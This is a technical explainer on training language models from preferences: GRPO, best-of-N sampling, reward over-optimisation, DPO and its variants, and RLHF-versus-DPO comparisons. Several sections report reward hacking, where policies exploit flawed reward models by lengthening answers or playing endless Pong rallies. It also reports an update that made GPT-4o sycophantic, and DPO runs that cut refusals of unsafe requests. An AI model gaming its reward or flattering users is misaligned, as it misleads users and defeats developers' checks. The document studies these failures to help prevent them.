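The value model is often as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward is given only at the last token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

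Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the scale of the rewards doesn't matter, but small differences can be magnified. Rewards of 1.99, 2, 2 and 2.01 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, even if the differences are only noise in the reward model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and only the KL term changes the policy. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model but common with a verifiable reward, because the answers may all be right or all wrong. The study handled ties by collecting answers with non-zero advantages until it had a full batch.

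GRPO saves memory but needs many more samples per prompt. DeepSeek used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each question with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The trained model solved 88.2% of GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and 51.7% of MATH. DeepSeek later applied the method to a much larger general-purpose model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with better benchmark results, especially where there was little SFT data.

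### Best-of-N sampling and memory

A developer can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N answers to each prompt and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. This is equivalent to sampling from a different policy. The usual formula for that policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with N, while the computation grows in proportion to N and must be repeated for every answer a user requests. Best-of-N is also an inexpensive way for a developer with little memory to test a reward model before committing to a training run.

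The methods differ in the models that they need:

| Method | Models that train | Frozen models |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model |
| Best-of-N | None | SFT model, reward model |

At two bytes per weight, each 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB of memory, and a model in training needs several times as much. Published counts of the models required vary because some leave out the reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three models for PPO, and Lambert describes GRPO as going from three sets of weights to two, both without counting the reward model. Leaving it out is correct if a program checks the answers, but RLHF needs it.

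### Over-optimisation

The reward model only approximates what people want, and its errors matter more the harder the policy trains against it. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised against them with PPO or best-of-N. The gold model could then score the results at every stage, which would be far too expensive with people.

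The smaller model's score kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold reward R:

Best-of-N: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b come from fitting the curve to each method separately. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but their β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) If b were zero, the gold reward would rise in proportion to d. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

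Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results at N = 60,000. Predicting the peak of a reinforcement-learning run from its early part is harder. Two hypothetical runs illustrate this. Both have a = 0.6, and their values of b differ by 5%.

| KL divergence | Gold reward if b = 0.20 | Gold reward if b = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
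| 9 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.63 |
| 225 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

At a KL divergence of 9, the two runs differ by less than 3%, which a short trial could easily miss. But they peak at divergences of 55 and 75, and by 400 one has lost its whole gain while the other has kept more than a third. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a trial a third as long as the full run would reach only about a ninth of its divergence.

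Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while b fell smoothly, and Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold reward for each size. More preference comparisons also led to higher gold rewards, but they write that the scaling of the coefficients with data was "not as cleanly described". This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to extrapolate from a small sample of comparisons.

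Despite their difference in size, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds generally, a small policy could show where to stop training a large one against the same reward model, but two sizes are not much evidence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in that data, and a policy that trains on the resulting scores will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the scores were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores would partly mean selecting positive noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise.

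The gold model is a language model with a similar architecture, so it may share errors with the models it tests, and the experiment leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want. But the rise and fall also occurs with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation but became worse with heavy optimisation, until higher reward-model scores went with lower human preference.

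### Signs of over-optimisation in a real run

A real project has no gold reward, and the reward model's score rises whether or not the answers improve. A developer can instead check how accurately the reward model judges the policy's current answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which this accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of chance, as the policy moved away from the SFT model. The gold reward collapsed in these experiments while the reward model's score continued to rise. Measuring the accuracy requires new labels, but 200 comparisons are enough to tell 70% from 50%, since the standard error is then about 3.5 percentage points.

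Direct comparisons with the SFT model's answers are also necessary, because RLHF can make a model worse. Ono and colleagues trained policies with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A gold model then compared the policies' answers with human-written ones. On Reddit summaries, the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 27% to 67%. On the general instructions of the AlpacaFarm benchmark, the win rate of a model of the same size fell from 38% to 27%.

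Numerical checks can miss a change that people notice at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour. Because the cause was a change in the reward rather than too many training steps, stopping the run earlier might not have been enough.

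### Ensembles, KL limits and early stopping

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines, usually lowering the combined score when the models disagree. Disagreement suggests that an answer is unlike those the models were trained on, so a high score may be a mistake. Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble of three with a single reward model and with their own method, SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would change the sign of the answer's advantage. The figures are percentage win rates against human-written answers.

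| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO, one reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Dr.GRPO, ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on summaries. On AlpacaFarm it prevented most of the damage but hardly improved on SFT. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size equal. This may have worsened its results, although larger members did not help on the Pythia task. Several of the ensemble's results come from one run each. SignCert-PO's lead also calls for caution, because its designers ran the comparison and chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores, which a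 developer would not have.

An ensemble also fails where all its members make the same mistake. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles of reward models that were pre-trained separately work better than ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning, but even separately pre-trained models share some failures. A developer with a small budget can usually afford only to fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained model.

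The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, making the policy settle sooner without changing the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They warned that this might depend on their settings, and later results suggest that it does. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training without any penalty usually gave only a modest gain over SFT on AlpacaFarm, while a tuned KL penalty combined with early stopping raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26.3% to 52.8%. Penalising steep gradients, which steers training towards solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights, worked better. A KL penalty can also be too weak to help. In Ono and colleagues' summary task, the gold reward collapsed when β was 0.001, even with SignCert-PO.

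Early stopping needs no extra computation, but the developer has to know when to stop. Ono and colleagues' smallest policy reached its best gold reward at a KL divergence of about 100, and they knew this only because they had a gold model. The right KL limit also depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though they did not test this by training policies.

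Collecting new comparisons during training deals with the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns about the answers the policy has begun to write. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × log k to the final gold reward. For the invented run with b = 0.20, two rounds would raise the reward at a KL divergence of 55 from 1.48 to about 2.5. They did not test the calculation's assumptions that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each new round also needs new labels, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to reserve some of it for later rounds.

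## Fine-tuning with DPO

A DPO run resembles SFT with a different loss, because DPO has no separate reward model and the policy generates no answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives that loss from the RLHF objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence.

### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose first that we know the reward of every answer. For one prompt, maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's answers, of

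log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results so that they sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling constant, the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. Substituting this definition shows that the quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

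If a prompt has only three possible answers and β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 for answer A, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for B and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for C. They sum to Z = 2.79, and dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in the fifth column.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
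| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

As β falls, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answer. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real prompt because it is a sum over every possible text. RLHF avoids computing it by using reinforcement learning to search for the best policy.

### The DPO loss

DPO uses the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

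r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π*(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)))

This holds in the three-answer example. For C, log(0.529/0.2) is 0.97, and for B, log(0.292/0.3) is −0.03. These values differ by 1, as do the rewards for C and B.

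It remains to put the policy in training in place of π* and make the known labels as likely as possible. If we call log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) the log-ratio of an answer, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

This is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They also prove that the substitution excludes no reward function. If the reference model gives every answer a non-zero probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, and reward functions with the same policy differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which does not affect comparisons between answers. The substitution also works for complete rankings, such as those the InstructGPT contractors produced.

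### A training step

1. Compute the log-probability of both answers under the frozen reference model. The pairs don't change, so a developer can do this once and store the results.
2. Compute the log-probabilities under the current policy, and subtract to get the two log-ratios.
3. Compute the loss and adjust the policy's weights to lower it.

The gradient of the loss is

−β × w × (∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected))

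where w = σ(implicit reward of the rejected answer − implicit reward of the preferred answer). A step therefore pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down and, as in reward-model training, it pushes harder on wrongly ranked pairs.

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 and w is 0.5. Later, the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, the margin between them is 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and w has dropped to 0.38. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.974 and w would be 0.62.

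The weighting matters because a log-probability has no lower limit. A method that simply raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one can go on lowering it for ever. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries, the model filled its answers with the word "when", repeated dozens of times. (The derivation in their appendix prints w with its sign reversed, which would give the most weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Their main text and code are right.)

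### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, so two policies can have the same loss even if one has made the preferred answer more likely and the other has made it less likely.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the preferred answer | +2 | −1 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected answer | −3 | −6 |
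| Loss at β = 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Preferred answer's probability, as a multiple of the reference | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| Rejected answer's probability, as a multiple of the reference | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Under policy 2, both answers have become less likely, and their lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. A developer can't detect it from the loss on held-out pairs either, and so should record the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately.

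Displacement is sometimes correct. In the three-answer example with β = 1, annotators prefer B to A, yet the best policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better still. But a pair made of A and B contains no information about C. The DPO loss on that pair is the same for every policy that makes B 1.63 times as likely as A, whether C has a probability of 0, 0.53 or 0.9, and it would be the same if C were a terrible answer.

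It may seem odd that the preferred answer can fall when every step pushes it up. The reason is that the answers share the model's weights. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for that token with a vector that represents the text so far. Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of their difference, (1, 1). Each unit of movement changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which helps "No" somewhat.)

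Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. The figures are averages over ten prompts, taken at the lowest point of each run.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Opposite answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
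| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The harmful cases are those where the two answers meant nearly the same thing.

The consequences were worse in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred to compliance. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour a very similar one, and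 much of that probability moved to compliant answers. The standard practice of sampling both answers from the model being trained makes such near-identical pairs more common.

Other experiments show the same pattern in less extreme forms. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trains on Anthropic's HH data, both answers can lose probability even as the margin between them grows. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which the lost probability moves to the answer the model already rated most likely. In the vision-language training that *ACPO* (2026) analyses, the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means that the preferred answers were still more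 likely than at the start, so this run doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition, but nearly all of its margin came from making the rejected answers less likely.

The harm from displacement depends on the task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to answers that are about as good. Displacement is riskier in mathematics because only a few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened performance in mathematics and reasoning.

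### Preventing displacement

One remedy is to remove pairs with similar answers, since they do the most damage. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how closely the model's internal vectors for the two answers match. Computing this score, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), takes one pass through the data and no training. They then trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained probability. A simpler measure, the number of characters that differ between the two answers, did not predict displacement.

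In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the drop returned above that. This remedy would suit a developer with little data poorly, since it would leave at most 750 of 5,000 pairs. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers to the loss uses every pair and also prevented the drop, but it raised the refusal rate less. A third option is to collect more distinct answers. Training on human-labelled pairs of answers from many models caused no displacement.

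Another approach changes the penalty in the objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. In that version, the best policy lowers the probability of each of those answers to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value, as long as some answer outside the dataset has an equal or higher reward. Training may stop well before that point, but the loss doesn't prevent it from getting that far. The paper's proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when an answer's probability is unchanged. In effect, β increases for an answer as that answer's probability falls.

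They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries.

| Epochs | Win rate of DPO (%) | Win rate of SquaredPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Among preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three epochs with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. An early fall with DPO is therefore unlikely to reverse. SquaredPO prevented the damage but barely improved on the starting model, and the two methods were almost equal on general benchmarks after one epoch. The experiment used LoRA and a β of 0.01, a tenth of Rafailov and colleagues' default, so DPO might deteriorate more slowly with a higher β, which sets a stronger penalty.

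### Where the equivalence with RLHF fails

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference model gives every answer some probability, the networks can represent the true reward and the best policy, and training has unlimited data and finds the exact optimum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that when the policy network is too limited, RLHF with an accurate reward model still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may not. DPO training favours the policy whose implicit rewards best fit the labels, and if the network can only represent imperfect policies, that policy may not have the highest reward. DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is too limited.

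According to Raheja and Pochhi, Song and colleagues showed that methods using fixed pairs, such as DPO, need data covering the answers of every policy that training might reach, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's answers. The example with A, B and C shows why. If the policy starts to write C during RLHF, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. That score may be wrong, but DPO on pairs of A and B doesn't score C.

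*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with DPO, which arises when annotators always prefer one answer to another. The Bradley–Terry model can reach a probability of 100% only if the difference in rewards is infinite. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Unanimous labels are usually an accident of small samples. If 80% of people prefer an answer but the dataset contains one label for the pair, the observed preference is 100% or 0%. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so DPO can always lower its training loss by increasing the difference in rewards.

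RLHF has the same flaw in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model never fits the labels perfectly, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early provides some of it.

Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats a typical alternative. This can't exceed 1, so the penalty remains effective even when the labels are unanimous. The loss for one pair is

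(log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer − 1/(2τ))²

where τ has the role of β. With τ = 0.1 the target for the difference is 5, and going beyond it increases the loss. (Formulas in print differ. Raheja and Pochhi's version sets a target twice as large for the same coefficient.)

IPO does not prevent displacement. Policies 1 and 2 in the earlier table both have a difference of exactly 5, so both have an IPO loss of zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but leaves the individual probabilities free, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that an IPO loss of zero doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. If the reference model's log-probability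 for the rejected answer is 8 higher than for the preferred one, moving the difference by 5 still leaves the rejected answer ahead by 3. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of possible answers, so their experiments provide little evidence of how much it helps a language model.

### KTO, SimPO and preference strength

Two other variants change what the method needs:

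- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs, and it weighs gains and losses differently, following a psychological theory of how people judge them.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, asking the preferred one to lead by a fixed margin.

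SimPO doesn't use a reference model, which saves memory but also removes the term that ties the policy to its starting point. It averages the log-probability over the tokens in an answer, which counteracts the tendency towards long answers.

None of these losses accounts for how strongly an annotator preferred an answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a method that requires a larger margin for stronger preferences and adjusts for how noisy the judgements on each prompt appear to be. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best version of the method won 21.62% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, against 16.39% for DPO and 15.30% for SimPO. However, the method needs labels of preference strength and trains five auxiliary policies before the final one.

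### Settings

An 80% preference corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a reward difference of log 4. For the best policy, the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one must rise by a factor of 4^(1/β) over the reference model. This factor is 16 at β = 0.5, about a million at β = 0.1 and about 10^60 at β = 0.01. At the lowest value, a run may well end long before it reaches the optimum, in which case the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves. Combining a small β with several epochs is therefore risky. It is sensible to start with one epoch and compare the result with the starting model before running a second.

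Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, with little tuning. They trained with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose linearly to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. These settings are a starting point for full fine-tuning of models up to about 6 billion parameters, the largest they tried, and may not carry over to other sizes. The warm-up uses 9,600 pairs. A developer training for one epoch on 5,000 pairs has only 78 steps, and so needs a shorter warm-up to reach the full learning rate.

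The reference model should be the SFT model that generated the answers in the pairs. This model is often unavailable for public datasets, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the preferred answers and used the result as both the reference model and the starting policy. This makes the reference model more likely to generate answers like those in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi warn that implicit rewards are unreliable for answers to which the reference model gives a very low probability.

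### Fixed or fresh pairs

Standard DPO is offline, which means that it uses a fixed set of pairs throughout. As the policy changes, those pairs resemble its own answers less and less. Online DPO replaces them during training:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. An annotator, a reward model or another language model marks the better one.
3. The policy takes a DPO step on the new pairs, and the cycle starts again.

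Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds, which is more practical when people supply the labels. When the policy begins to write an answer like C, that answer soon appears in the pairs, and labellers reject it if it is bad. Even with fresh pairs, DPO can still do worse than RLHF. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen to online DPO when the policy network can't represent the best policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to that of RLHF.

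HyPO, a hybrid method, needs no new labels. It computes the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from answers the current policy generates. The penalty therefore covers answers outside the dataset, but HyPO still has no labels showing which of those answers are good. Full online DPO adds those labels but, unlike offline DPO, requires generating text during training. If a learned reward model supplies the labels, the risk of over-optimisation also returns.

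## Choosing between RLHF and DPO

Neither RLHF nor DPO produces the better model in every comparison. Many of the conflicting results make sense once we separate the loss function from the source of the training answers. Training on new answers from the current policy usually beats training on a fixed set of pairs, and this difference matters more than the choice of loss. But new answers must be scored, so the choice between RLHF and DPO depends largely on whether the developer has a good reward model.

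### PPO against DPO

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, it did better than PPO in their tests. Shi and colleagues point out that the PPO reward model in those tests was fairly weak, as it started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. Two comparisons from 2024 favoured PPO. According to Raheja and Pochhi, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found PPO superior with careful tuning, while Ivison and colleagues measured a gain of 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO and 8% from better preference data. On those figures, a developer with time to make only one of these changes would gain more from improving the data.

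The 2024 paper on PPO adds that DPO can favour an answer missing from its preference pairs even if the reference model would never write it, whereas PPO's KL penalty prevents this. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in a direct test on Anthropic's HH data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's more often than the reverse.

A much larger comparison, with 17 algorithms and over 3,500 training runs, was unfavourable to PPO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. A 7-billion-parameter model then compared the trained models' answers to 200 prompts with those of the SFT model. The table includes REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping.

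| Method | Win rate over SFT, summaries (%) | Win rate over SFT, conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |

With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the results don't show whether DPO or GRPO is better. PPO's deficit of about 10 points is harder to attribute to chance, but it may reflect tuning. Each algorithm had a small grid of three settings with three values each, and PPO's third setting was the sampling temperature. More importantly, the experiment used online DPO, which collected new preferences during training, so it doesn't show that DPO on fixed pairs beats PPO.

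### Fixed and fresh answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how recently the model writing the answers had been updated, while keeping the judge the same. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked the mathematics answers. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the chat answers, and DPO paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In semi-online DPO, the model that wrote the answers received the policy's latest weights every few steps, and in online DPO it received them at every step.

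| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Online DPO and GRPO have very different losses but nearly the same accuracy in mathematics, and both beat offline DPO. The training answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the model that generates them every 100 steps gave 58.9% accuracy, although the same interval made chat training unstable. A developer who can't generate and train at the same time could therefore alternate between them. *Humanline* (2025) reviews earlier work that fits this pattern. In that work, PPO on a fixed dataset performs about as well as offline DPO, and online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with standard PPO.

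The chat results need some caution because the reward model gave long answers higher scores and the policy learned to exploit this, although the AlpacaEval figures correct for length. Online training on chat alone also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, so a developer should test skills that the training data leaves out.

The online methods in this experiment also had a reward model that was already trained on other people's comparisons and could label as many new answers as training required. A developer without such a model, and with only 5,000 pairs of their own, would have to train one on those pairs, and its mistakes could cancel the benefit of new answers.

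### When a model cannot represent the truth

With unlimited data, RLHF has the advantage if only the policy network is too limited, and DPO has the advantage if only the reward model is. If both are too limited, either method can do better. RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly the same functions. In that case, online DPO can outperform both, because it concentrates its limited capacity on answers the policy actually produces.

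Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using a dataset about safe answers. RLHF beat online DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing the lower half of its layers. Online DPO won when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and also when both models were weak. These results agree with the theory, but RLHF had an advantage when it won, because its reward model was the same model that defined the true reward, and no developer has access to the true reward.

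### Why a reward model can need fewer comparisons

With limited data, RLHF may have an advantage even if both networks are large enough. Suppose annotators care only about whether an answer ends with a source. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 1. A reward model has to learn just this one feature.

A DPO policy has a harder task because it writes from left to right, so it has to favour openings that tend to lead to a source. If the reference model adds a source to 90% of answers with opening A and 10% of those with opening B, the best policy multiplies A's probability by 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55 and B's by 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17, before rescaling. The right factor for each opening depends on how often the reference model follows it with a source, as well as on the reward, and DPO has to learn these factors from labelled pairs. An RLHF policy needs them too, but it can learn them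 from its own answers, which the reward model scores without new labels.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for answers of two tokens and rewards that are a weighted sum of d features, of which only k matter. With n comparisons, the squared error of the reward model can shrink as (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. Ignoring constants, DPO's bound is about 49 times the reward model's if d is 4,096 and k is 10. They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features matter in a real reward model. At 5%, k is about 205 and DPO's bound is only 2.4 times the reward model's.

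The proof has limited bearing on practice. The fast rate requires a search for the best small set of features, which quickly becomes infeasible as d grows. The guaranteed error of a practical alternative shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The lower limit on DPO's error holds only when n is at least roughly d², and with that much data the practical method's guarantee is no better than that limit.

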